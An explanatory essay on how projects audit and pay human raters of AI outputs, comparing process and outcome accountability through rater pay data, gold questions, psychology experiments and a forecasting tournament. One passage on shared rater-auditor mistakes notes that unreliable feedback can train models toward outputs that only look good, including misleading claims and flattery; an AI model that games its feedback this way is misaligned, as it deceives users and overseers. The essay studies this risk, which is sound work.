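# Process and Outcome Accountability in Incentives for Human Raters of AI Outputs

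## What raters do, and two ways of holding them to account

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from huge collections of text and then write text. The companies that build them pay human raters, also called annotators or labellers, to judge what the models write. Raters mark errors, score answers or choose the better of two, and developers use their judgments to train new models and measure existing ones.

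A company that buys such judgments needs a way to tell careful ones from careless ones. It can evaluate how a rater reached a judgment, which is process accountability, or whether the judgment was right, which is outcome accountability. The choice is much older than AI. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) traces disputes over it through intelligence analysis, public schools, auditing and health care. The same two words also name methods of training models. Process supervision rewards a model's reasoning steps, and outcome supervision rewards its final answer. These training methods are separate from the evaluation of raters.

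### Two items, and where the ratings go

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. In a typical item, a user has asked why some lakes are green. The answer is that the lakes contain algae that thrive on phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater must check the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater searches the web and chooses "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported" or "Disputed", or indicates that the sentence makes no factual claim. A sentence is "Accurate" only if every claim in it is correct and no reputable source contradicts it. In the first round of the study, 475 people averaged about 25 ratings an hour per person.

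The other common format is the pairwise preference item, in which the rater sees one prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. A worker in India for the platform Outlier told AlgorithmWatch, in *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that the job was to "analyze, validate, and compare two answers". Suppose the prompt is again the question about green lakes. Answer A explains algae and nutrients in three plain sentences. Answer B covers the same ground correctly at three times the length and adds advice for people with garden ponds. Careful raters will split on which is better, and no fact settles it. If 60 in 100 of them would choose A, that percentage is worth knowing. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats one rater's choice as a single random draw from that population.

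*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference ratings in training.

1. Raters rank different outputs for the same prompt.
2. Where several raters judged the same outputs, the project combines their rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that assigns a score to any output.
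4. The developer adjusts the LLM so that its outputs earn higher scores.

The usual reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict raters' choices from scores. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that about 73% of raters will choose A. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, does without the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. Some ratings are not used for training. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google told the Guardian its quality raters help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact" its models.

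### Why pay matters

Careful work takes time, but the buyer sees only the label. One rater may check the lake sentence against two sources while another clicks "Accurate" after five seconds, and both submit the same label.

Paying raters per item rewards speed. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. A rater who earned that wage and completed 25 ratings an hour would make 60 cents a rating. If a project paid 60 cents per item instead, a rater who spent 30 seconds on each would make $72 an hour. Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but raters earn the same whether they read the outputs or just click through them.

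Economists call this moral hazard, where one party pays another for effort that is burdensome to make and that the payer cannot observe. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe a rater by a commitment level, θ, which is the share of items on which the rater works carefully instead of guessing. If p is the share of careful raters who would choose answer A, the chance that a rater chooses A is θp + (1 − θ)/2. On the lake pair, with p at 60%, a fully committed rater picks A 60% of the time and a pure guesser picks it 50% of the time, so a single label is almost no evidence of which of the two produced it.

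The company also can't judge a rater's work by how the finished model performs, because training mixes the work of many raters with data from other sources. Even raters acting in good faith can give poor ratings. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues name exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes.

### Process, outcome and hybrid accountability

Patil and colleagues define pure process accountability as evaluating people on their efforts with minimal regard for results, and pure outcome accountability as the reverse. Most real systems are hybrids that give some weight to each, and the weights depend on the task. Hybrid accountability for raters means evaluating them on both and stating the weights.

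The right answer for the lake sentence is "Accurate". To judge process, an auditor grades the rater's justification out of ten. The justification is a written explanation of what the rater searched for, which sources turned up, and why they support the rating. To judge outcome, the rater gets ten points for the right label and none for a wrong one. Three imaginary raters would score as follows.

| What the rater did | Process | Outcome | Hybrid, equal weights |
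|---|---|---|---|
| Read two sources, answered "Accurate" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Read two sources, misread one, answered "Inaccurate" | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Guessed "Accurate" | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With equal weights, the guesser still scores higher than the rater who did the work but made a mistake, so a project that chooses a "balanced" scheme favors the guesser. That order reverses once process carries more than about 56% of the weight. The scores in the process column are also reliable only if the auditor can tell a real search from an invented one, which may not be possible when a rater can write a plausible justification afterward.

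According to Patil and colleagues, advocates of process accountability argue that people should answer for what they control and that paying for results rewards luck. Opponents reply that employees end up following the approved steps mechanically and then using them to excuse poor results. For example, a rater might paste the same three links under every rating.

The objection about luck is strong when a rater is judged on one item, but it weakens as the number of items grows. On 20 items with two possible answers each, a rater who guesses can expect to get 10 right, while a rater who is right three times in four can expect to get 15. But rating more items doesn't help someone who happens to get harder items than everyone else, so the complaint about fairness still applies in that case.

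### Gold questions, spot checks and later verification

Projects commonly check raters by mixing gold questions into their ordinary work. A gold question is an item whose answer the project already knows. The lake sentence becomes one once the project stores "Accurate" as its answer. A project can also test raters by planting a flaw, which means deliberately putting an error into an output. If someone changes "fertilizers" to "poisons", the project knows the right rating is "Inaccurate" because it introduced the error.

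In a spot check, a second person, usually an expert, judges a random sample of the rater's finished work. Later verification means waiting until events, tests or further investigation show whether the rating was right. This may take only a test run if the rater judged computer code, but a rating of a forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known.

Gold questions, spot checks and later verification are usually outcome checks. Each compares the rater's final label with a reference answer, regardless of how the rater reached it. A spot check becomes a process check when the auditor grades the justification instead of the label. The auditor might then give high marks to a rating she disagrees with, because the rater's search was sound and the reasons followed from it.

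Software can do a small part of this. Jain and colleagues also hired people to write model fact-checks, and a program blocked any submission that left a claim without cited evidence or misquoted a search result. This check catches missing steps but not bad reasoning.

The self-consistency check fits neither category neatly. The project gives a rater the same item twice and compares the two answers. This can expose guessing without a reference answer, but a rater who makes the same mistake both times passes.

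### How projects audit and pay raters in 2025 and 2026

The current system relies on an honour code or on what Liu and colleagues, in their paper on golden questions, call "cumbersome expert-based checking". Research papers describe this checking most exactly.

For *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), people hired to write test questions could start only after scoring 95% on gold jobs. Auditors then reviewed 10% of the finished jobs and accepted or rejected them with feedback. For *StoryAlign* (2026), students of English scored competing stories, and the researchers reviewed a random sample after every 50 groups of ratings.

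Lower-paid crowd work comes with stricter rules. The raters for *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) earned $7.50 an hour on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers added attention checks at a rate of 10% and accepted a rater's work only if the rater passed every one. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) describes a similar rule for its crowd workers, with hidden checks making up 5–10% of the questions. Its three expert raters earned $30 an hour plus a performance bonus. In one arm of their study, Jain and colleagues tied a bonus directly to outcomes, paying an amount equal to the hourly rate to anyone who completed at least six ratings with 80% accuracy.

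Commercial pay varies widely. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report based largely on figures from the recruitment platform Mercor, gives $12–25 an hour for simple tasks and $75–200 for licensed professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys.

Less is public about how the platforms audit. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese report from 凤凰网, describes one Mercor project in which tasks took several hours each and then went to other workers for review. The company also required monitoring software on the worker's computer. Such software records activity, but it provides process accountability only if someone uses the record to evaluate how the rater reached a judgment.

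Time limits are also incentives, and they can conflict with the others. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Google rater's account from the Guardian. Her time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with a set time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. A contractor told bianet, in *Humans in the machine*, that her client sharply cut the time allowed and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. This evidence comes from a union's survey and a handful of interviews, so it cannot show how common these practices are. Where pay is withheld for running over, a rater can lose money by checking a second source, even if the project's guidelines require it.

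### Being right and agreeing with the auditor

Most of these checks share a weakness, which is that they measure agreement even when the result is called "accuracy". Jain and colleagues report that individual raters were 75.1% accurate, meaning that the raters matched the majority verdict of three other people with special training in fact-checking. That is a good standard, and the researchers found the verdicts very accurate when they reviewed some of them by hand.

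The gap matters more as the auditor gets worse. Suppose an auditor is right on 90% of two-way items. A perfect rater will agree with her 90% of the time. A rater who has learned to answer exactly as she would, mistakes included, will agree with her 100% of the time but be right on only 90% of items, so any bonus for agreement favours that rater over the perfect one.

The problem is worse for preference items, because they may have no correct answer. If careful people split 60 to 40 between two answers, a careful rater and a careful auditor will agree on 52% of such items (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 50% if both flipped coins.

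Whether agreement is a fault depends on what a project's designers want from its raters. Coyne points out that designers sometimes want raters to extend the designers' judgments to new cases, as when the question is which answer best fits company policy. A rating is then right if it matches what the designers would have decided. OpenAI took roughly this approach in 2022, when it screened out most applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic did not filter on agreement and let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

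If raters' job is to supply evidence about facts, the designers' answers can be wrong, and a rater's disagreement with them may be the valuable part of the rating. Coyne argues that a project whose raters represent the public's preferences should avoid gold labels altogether and should not expect raters to agree with one another.

Training pushes the model towards whatever earns raters' approval. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can reward outputs that only look good, including misleading claims and flattery. Random mistakes partly cancel out when many people rate the same output, but mistakes that raters share with their auditor do not. The auditor's spot checks miss these shared mistakes, so the reward model learns them as if they were preferences. Planted flaws and later verification offer some protection, since neither has to rely on the auditor's opinion. But planted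 flaws test only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and many ratings are never followed by an event that could prove them wrong.

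## What laboratory experiments found about the two kinds of accountability

Psychologists were comparing process and outcome accountability long before people were paid to rate AI outputs. In a typical experiment, students make predictions from a few pieces of information, such as the features of a new phone. The researchers tell some students that they will have to explain how they made their predictions, and tell the others that they will be judged only on accuracy. Because the researchers already know the right answers, they can score both groups much as a project scores raters on gold questions.

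Until about 2011, the results mostly favoured process accountability. Later experiments showed that its advantage depends on the task, and some found no advantage.

### The early case for process accountability

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found early evidence that outcome accountability can worsen judgment in a 1986 experiment, which De Langhe describes in *Contingencies*, a 2011 dissertation from Rotterdam. Participants saw three of a student's course grades and guessed whether the student had graduated with honours. The researchers gave them a rule, which was to guess "honours" if at least two of the grades were A's, and told them it would be right 70% of the time. Participants whose evaluation and rewards depended on accuracy strayed from the rule more often than the control group and did worse.

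Straying from a rule like this lowers accuracy. Someone who follows it for all 100 students can expect to get 70 right, while someone who follows it for 70 and does the opposite for the other 30 can expect to get only 58 right (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30), unless they can spot the exceptions. A rater with a bonus for accuracy might overrule the project's guidelines in the same way. Patil and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, since people who answer for results may look for better methods when the official one is poor.

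Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, studied people who keep putting money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. The study compared several ways of making decision makers more responsive to evidence. One of the most effective was to evaluate people on how they reached the decision instead of how it turned out. Setting a minimum target in advance, and changing policy if the project missed it, also worked well.

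Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two kinds of accountability in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996). According to De Langhe, their process-accountable participants were more consistent and better calibrated than the outcome-accountable ones. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of those events happen. Consistency matters to a rating project because a rater who scores the same answer 4 on Monday and 2 on Thursday adds noise, even if the average of the two is right.

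Process accountability also had a drawback in this work. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) note in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's process-accountable participants took irrelevant information into account more often. A rater who has to fill in a justification box might start to count an answer's length or tone simply because they are easy to write about.

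Brtek and Motowidlo's 2002 experiment is closer to a rater's job. Participants judged managers' leadership potential from interviews, and the researchers checked the judgments against ratings from the managers' supervisors. De Langhe reports that the process-accountable participants were more accurate. The researchers also scored participants' attentiveness, including whether they sat alertly, took notes and thought about the interview afterwards. Differences in attentiveness statistically explained the accuracy advantage.

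The timing of the demand for justification also matters. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, participants read people's answers to a personality test and predicted how those people would behave. Some participants learned before reading that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned only afterwards, and some never had to justify them. Those who knew in advance made more accurate predictions and had more appropriate confidence in them than either of the other groups. The demand seems to work by changing how people read the evidence, so it should help less if raters learn about it only after they have read the output.

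Patil and colleagues summarise how researchers usually explain the early results. A demand for accuracy can raise stress until thinking becomes rigid, and it gives people no guidance on how to be accurate. People who answer for their process know they are safe as long as they use a method they can defend. But De Langhe knew of no experiment that had directly tested why outcome accountability did harm.

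In the one exception to these good results, Slaughter, Bagger and Li found in 2006 that pressure to justify a procedure could make people fall for the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar option look better. Process-accountable participants also adopted narrower strategies. The decoy effect could matter when raters rank three or more answers, because a weak third answer may give them an easy reason to prefer one of the other two.

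### When cues add up and when they interact

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) raised a more serious challenge in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*. They argued that earlier experiments had used only one kind of task, one that suits process accountability.

The researchers distinguished two ways of making a prediction. In cue abstraction, a person learns how much each cue, or piece of information, matters and adds up the effects. An expert predicting a new phone's sales this way might reason that its long battery life will help and its awkward software will hurt, so it should sell moderately well. In exemplar-based judgment, a person relies on memory of whole cases. An expert using this method might make the same prediction after remembering a similar phone that sold moderately well. The researchers expected process accountability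 to encourage cue abstraction and have no effect on exemplar-based judgment.

Adding up cues works in an elemental task, where each cue has the same effect whatever the other cues are. It fails in a configural task, where the effect of one cue depends on the others. In the first study, participants predicted the popularity of simple phones for elderly people. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. If red, wide and five-button phones score 1 on those features and the alternatives score 0, the elemental version used this formula:

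popularity = 1 + 3 × red + 2 × wide + 1 × five buttons

The configural version transformed that result, E, into 7 − ⅔ × (E − 4)². Both versions then added small random errors, so even a perfect learner could not predict every score exactly. Without those errors, four of the eight phones would have scored as follows.

| Phone | Elemental task | Configural task |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, tall, four buttons | 1 | 1 |
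| Red, tall, four buttons | 4 | 7 |
| Blue, wide, five buttons | 4 | 7 |
| Red, wide, five buttons | 7 | 1 |

In the elemental task, red always adds three points. In the configural task, it adds six points to the tall phone and takes six away from the wide one. These effects cancel out across all eight phones, as do those of shape and buttons. A learner who studies each feature separately therefore learns nothing useful and has to remember whole phones.

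Rating AI outputs can be either kind of task. It is elemental if a guideline deducts two points for each factual error and one for each missing source. Judging length in a preference item is more often configural. In the two answers about green lakes, for example, the extra advice about garden ponds would help a user who owns a pond but waste the time of one who doesn't.

In the first study, 131 students each made 120 predictions of a phone's popularity and saw the actual popularity after each one. The researchers told the process-accountable students that they would have to justify their strategy in an interview and would be scored on the quality of their justification. The outcome-accountable students expected to be scored only on accuracy. Everyone signed a form allowing the researchers to share the scores with other participants and instructors.

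Process accountability improved accuracy in the elemental task, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the configural task. A second study with 87 students found the same pattern. On its elemental task, which used a popularity scale from 0 to 10, the typical error was 2.46 points under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability, a reduction of about 10%. The third study, with 86 participants, used only an elemental task. The typical error was 1.38 under process accountability and 1.71 under outcome accountability, a reduction of 19%. Each difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is substantial for a change of a few sentences in the instructions.

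In these experiments, neither kind of accountability had a significant advantage on configural tasks. Patil and colleagues describe the experiments as showing that outcome accountability improved performance on those tasks, but the results don't support that.

The researchers also tested the explanation in the third study by fitting two mathematical models to each person's predictions. One model added up cues, and the other compared each phone with remembered phones. Among people who scored low on a questionnaire about rational thinking, process accountability made the adding-up model fit better. Neither kind of accountability changed how well the memory model fitted. People who scored high on the questionnaire relied on adding up cues to a similar extent under both kinds of accountability.

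Similarly, in the second study, process accountability improved elemental predictions for people who scored low on a short test of analytical reasoning but made no difference for those who scored high. If this carries over to AI ratings, requiring justifications would help most where raters don't already work analytically, and a project might gain little by requiring them from specialists who do.

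In the first study, process-accountable students rated their own thinking as more thorough and systematic than outcome-accountable students rated theirs (3.82 versus 3.54 on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5). They did so in both tasks, but the extra thought made them more accurate only in the elemental task. An auditor grading effort from their justifications for the configural task might have given high marks to careful reasoning that had not improved the answers.

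Attention to the process may do harm in some tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an experiment by DeCaro and colleagues in which videotaping people made them worse at learning categories that required combining several features at once, but not categories that followed a rule. De Langhe cites Wilson and Schooler, who found that asking people to analyse the reasons for their preferences reduced their agreement with experts. These experiments did not test process accountability itself, but they are a reason to be careful with monitoring software and compulsory justifications when raters judge style or overall quality.

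### Two results that other researchers could not confirm

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that process accountability would hurt performance on configural tasks, because people would stop relying on their memories of past cases and look for rules they could explain. In their first experiment, 144 people judged the toxicity of imaginary bugs from the length of the legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots. The formula for toxicity multiplied some of these cues together, so their effects depended on one another. Each participant made 250 training judgments and saw the correct answer after every one. They then judged 15 new bugs four times each in a test without feedback.

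One group also had to justify 20 of the training judgments, picked at random so that nobody could prepare. They had to explain each judgment well enough for another person to reach the same number without being told it. A second group only stated how much each feature had contributed, and a third explained nothing.

The justifications neither reduced accuracy nor changed the way people made their judgments. On the test items, the data were about five and a half times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did (a Bayes factor of about 5.5). Justifications did not help in the second experiment either, although it used an elemental task, for which de Langhe's results suggest a benefit. The only effect was that people felt less confident about the judgments they had to justify.

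Pay may explain part of the disagreement. In the bug experiment, everyone earned money for accuracy, with an average bonus of €2.90 on top of €13 an hour. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore tested the effect of adding justifications to an outcome incentive, whereas de Langhe and colleagues compared one kind of accountability with the other, so both results could be right. The bug experiment is the closer comparison for a project that already pays raters for accuracy, and it gives little reason to expect justifications to make ratings more accurate.

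Participants could also win a €50 voucher, and their chances improved the more closely another person could reproduce their judgments from their written justifications. This rewarded clear explanations, regardless of whether the method they described was good.

The finding on failing projects has held up less well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's experiment and marks it as failed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues made the attempt in 2021, following the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, and found no effect. They also found none in a second experiment with more participants and stronger accountability instructions. Simonson and Staw's result is therefore weak support for process accountability, although reviews cited it for decades as one of the main benefits.

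### What participants thought the researchers wanted

Patil and colleagues make two criticisms of the experiments that apply even to results that other researchers have repeated. The first is that process-accountable participants usually had to guess what the researchers would consider a good method, whereas outcome-accountable participants were often told exactly what their answers would be compared with, such as a statistical model or an expert's judgment.

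This uncertainty may have helped them, because people who don't know what an evaluator wants tend to look at the evidence from several sides so that they can defend themselves against any objection. Most organisations, however, tell employees what they want. A rater with a 40-page guideline and a checklist knows which reasons the auditor will accept, and it is safest to give those reasons. Patil and colleagues warn that process accountability can then lead people to conform, even to a bad procedure.

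Participants in the two groups may also have formed different impressions of how much the researchers respected them. Process-accountable participants usually expected an interview about their thinking, which could suggest that the researchers valued their views, while outcome-accountable participants often expected only a score or a bonus. Small changes in wording can also convey more or less respect. "Help us to understand why you see things as you do" is friendlier than "defend your views", though both ask for a justification. Part of the apparent benefit of process accountability could therefore come from respectful treatment, which a project could also give to raters it judges on accuracy.

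*Accountability systems and group norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) reports two experiments on the risk of conformity, in which people predicted how job applicants would perform. The job required abstract thinking in one experiment and orderly procedures in the other. The idea behind the work is that process accountability makes people stick to accepted practice, which helps if the practice is good. Outcome accountability makes them depart from it, which helps if the practice is bad and they have a better idea. The choice between process and outcome accountability in a rating project therefore depends partly on how good the guidelines are.

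Better guidance can matter as well as the type of accountability. RSM, the business school in Rotterdam, describes an investment experiment in which some participants expected to be evaluated on how close they came to the best amount to invest. Others had to write a justification and expected to be evaluated on their reasoning. Half of each group also received a diagram of how one part of the business affected the next. The diagram could greatly improve decisions, even when it showed linear effects and the real ones were more complicated. A rough picture of what makes an answer useful might likewise help raters make better judgments, though the experiment did not involve judging AI outputs.

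Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, point out that most earlier experiments lasted a single session and gave people little chance to learn from their evaluations. A rater may work for months, and in that time she could learn from an accuracy bonus which mistakes she makes, or she could learn which phrases the auditors like.

### Testing the 2022 meta-analysis

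Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022) combined the results of nine experiments from seven papers in a meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*. They measured the difference in performance between the two kinds of accountability in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring process accountability over outcome accountability.

Across all nine experiments the difference was −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.03, so neither kind had a clear advantage. The researchers then divided the experiments by task complexity. The difference was −0.48 (−0.62 to −0.33) for the six complex tasks, favouring outcome accountability, and 0.96 (0.72 to 1.20) for the three simple tasks, favouring process accountability.

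These results suggest judging process on simple tasks and outcomes on complex ones, though the evidence is much weaker than the narrow intervals imply. The researchers' tables list the following experiments.

| Task | People judged on outcome | People judged on process | Complexity score | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | 207 | 215 | 3 | Complex |
| Predicting job applicants' performance, abstract work | 39 | 40 | 2 | Complex |
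| Predicting job applicants' performance, orderly work | 39 | 40 | 1 | Simple |
| Judging interviews | 80 | 0 | 1 | Simple |
| Generating product ideas | 37 | 36 | 0 | Simple |
| Negotiating a sales contract | 15 | 15 | 2 | Complex |
| Predicting phones' popularity | 43 | 44 | 3 | Complex |
| Decision-making simulation, first experiment | 44 | 46 | 3 | Complex |
| Decision-making simulation, second experiment | 207 | 215 | 2 | Complex |

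Some of the numbers in the table must be wrong. It lists nobody in the process group of Brtek and Motowidlo's interview experiment, which would make a comparison impossible. It also gives the same group sizes for the second simulation and the forecasting tournament. The numbers add up to 1,362 people, but the article gives a total of 1,080.

These may be copying errors that did not affect the calculations. Larger experiments produce narrower confidence intervals, so the published intervals roughly indicate the sample sizes used. The interval for complex tasks is about as wide as expected if the second simulation had around 90 participants instead of 422. The interval for simple tasks fits an interview experiment with about 80 people in each group. These widths suggest that the arithmetic is sound, but only the original data could confirm it.

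The division into simple and complex tasks is a bigger problem. Two doctoral candidates in nursing scored each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity. According to the article, a task counted as complex if its mean score was 2 or 3. But the classification in the table is based on the total of the three scores, and no total is above 3. The highest mean is therefore 1, so all nine tasks would be simple under the stated rule. A single point separates the two groups, so a different pair of scorers could easily have put several experiments in the other group.

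The phone experiment shows a difference between tasks that these scores miss. Sharon and colleagues class the experiment as complex, with a score of 3. The group sizes match those in de Langhe's second study, in which about half of the students had the elemental task and the other half the configural one. Combining the two groups hides the difference that the study set out to test. Students in both groups saw three features and made one prediction at a time, so the tasks were equally complex by most ordinary measures. They differed in whether the cues interacted.

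It is also unclear whether the researchers gave every result the correct sign. For three of the six complex tasks, a lower score means better performance. The tournament used Brier scores, which measure how far forecasts were from what happened, while the negotiation and phone experiments measured costs and errors. These scores must be reversed before they are combined with scores where higher is better, and the article does not mention this step. If the researchers missed it for one experiment, they counted an advantage for process accountability as an advantage for outcome accountability, or the reverse.

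Even if every number is right, the experiments disagree too much for a single average to be very informative. Chance alone would produce a value of about 8 on the researchers' test of disagreement, and the actual value was 180. From this they calculate that 96% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments (180 minus 8, divided by 180). Task complexity does not explain those differences, because the figure is still 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones.

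The published intervals don't reflect this disagreement, because the researchers weighted each experiment by its precision, which treats all of them as measurements of one true effect. A rough calculation that allows for real differences between experiments, but keeps the averages unchanged, widens the interval for complex tasks to about −1.1 to 0.1, which includes no difference. The interval for simple tasks widens to about 0.3 to 1.6, which still favours process accountability. However, that result rests on three experiments, and one of them counted how many product ideas people came up with, which is weak evidence about how accurately people rate.

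Despite these doubts, the finding that neither kind of accountability is always better still holds, because the individual experiments support it without any averaging. The best evidence for process accountability comes from tasks in which people can add up separate cues, where de Langhe and colleagues found an advantage three times. Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage may shrink or vanish when people are also paid for accuracy. For a project using this evidence, whether the cues in its ratings add up or interact is a more useful question than whether the task seems complex.

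The evidence for outcome accountability on complex tasks is weaker. The configural phone tasks showed no significant difference, and the forecasting tournament accounts for about half of the weight in the −0.48 figure. Sharon and colleagues describe all nine experiments as laboratory studies, but the tournament ran for ten months and asked people about events whose outcomes nobody yet knew.

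## What a ten-month forecasting tournament found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament as part of a contest that began in 2011. Five research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, argue that such contests expose mistakes that ordinary language hides. Someone who says an event "might happen" could mean a probability of 10% or 90%, so she is hard to prove wrong. Their own programme, the Good Judgment Project, won the contest.

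*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists the eight standards that a 2007 directive set for intelligence analysts. Most concern method, such as describing how reliable the sources are and separating evidence from assumptions. Accuracy comes last, with a warning that it can be difficult to establish. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) called this approach a bet on an untested theory that analysts who follow the standards make more accurate judgments. They also suspected that managers might give high marks for process to analysts whose opinions they shared. A rating project that grades justifications makes a similar bet unless it checks whether the raters with the best justifications are also right more often.

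### Who took part and what they had to do

Chang, Atanasov, Patil, Mellers and Tetlock tested the two kinds of accountability in the contest's fourth year, from 22 August 2014 to 10 June 2015. Their article, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), reports on 1,850 forecasters, whom they recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. About 94% of the forecasters had a university degree, and 39% had taken part the year before.

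The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex any more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015, or whether the World Health Organization would report a confirmed case of Ebola in a European Union country before 1 June 2015. For each question, they gave a probability and could add a written justification. They could change their forecast until the question closed.

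Everyone began with the same 90-minute online course, called CHAMPS KNOW, an acronym for ten pieces of advice. The C stands for "comparison classes", which means looking up how often similar events have happened. For example, someone forecasting whether a president will fall from power should start with how often incumbents lose power. Other parts covered adjusting a forecast as news arrives, learning from past mistakes and working out who holds power in a country.

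The researchers randomly assigned each forecaster to one of three groups. At the end of the course, the forecasters learned how the researchers would judge them.

| Accountability | People | What counted | Feedback during the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 619 | Accuracy, however they achieved it | Accuracy scores as questions closed, about three times a month, and a ranking |
| Process | 609 | Quality of the forecasting process | A process score every month and examples of good justifications |
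| Hybrid | 622 | Both, with equal weights | Both kinds of score |

About a third of each group worked alone, and the rest worked in teams of 13. Accountability affected individuals and teams similarly, so the researchers combined them for most of the results. The 2022 meta-analysis seems to include only the people who worked alone and to swap the sizes of the two groups, which were actually 215 under outcome accountability and 207 under process accountability.

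The process group also found out how the questions turned out, so its members could learn from their errors, although they received their detailed accuracy scores only after the tournament ended. The experiment therefore compares two ways of judging people who all knew the results. It can't show what happens to people who answer for their process and never learn whether they were right. A rater could easily be in that position if an auditor grades only the rater's justifications.

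The process group may also have misunderstood how they would be judged. In the published copy of their feedback letter, the researchers first say that they will judge the recipients on "the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)" and then explain the process scores. This may be an error in the copy. If the forecasters received the letter in that form, some of them may have concentrated on accuracy, which would have made the groups more alike.

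### How the researchers scored accuracy

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. The option that occurs counts as 1 and every other option as 0. Suppose a forecaster says that option A is 75% likely and option B is 25% likely, and A occurs. Her score is:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

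If B had occurred, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. Lower scores are better. Someone who is certain scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong, and someone who says 50% scores 0.5 either way.

Under this rule, a forecaster worsens her expected score by exaggerating her confidence. If she believes that A is 75% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.375 (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125). Claiming to be certain of A would worsen it to 0.5, and so would a cautious forecast of 50%.

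The researchers scored each forecast for every day it stood and then averaged the daily scores, which rewarded people for updating promptly. Suppose a question is open for 30 days and the event occurs. A forecaster who says 75% for 20 days and 95% for the last 10 scores 0.085. If she had moved to 95% ten days sooner, she would have scored 0.045.

### How they scored process

Process scores ran from 0 to 100. Half of the points came from what forecasters did on the platform and half from what other people thought of their justifications.

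1. They searched the data from the three previous years for behaviour that went with accuracy. They chose four measures: the number of forecasts per question, the number of links in each justification, the number of clicks on news stories, and the number of "key comments", which were justifications that the forecasters themselves had marked as especially useful.
2. They took the logarithm of each measure, so that going from 10 clicks to 20 earned as much as going from 20 to 40. They then put the measures on a common scale and weighted them equally.
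3. They converted the totals into points, with 0 for the lowest forecaster and 50 for the highest.
4. They showed the key comments to other trained forecasters, who were not competing with the writers and could not see their names or probabilities. These readers graded each comment from 1 to 5 for its usefulness and for how insightfully it applied the training. On average, about 11 people graded each comment.
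5. They corrected for harsh and lenient readers. If a reader usually graded comments half a point lower than other readers of the same comments, the researchers added half a point to all her grades.
6. They averaged the grades for each writer, converted them into another 0 to 50 points and added the two halves together.

For people in teams, the researchers added measures of teamwork to the first half, such as the length of their forum posts.

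The forecasters knew roughly how the researchers calculated the first half of the score, but not which measures they used. That made it hard to collect points by clicking on links at random. There were still low-effort comments, and the researchers removed those that contained only text from a drop-down menu, about 60% of which came from one forecaster.

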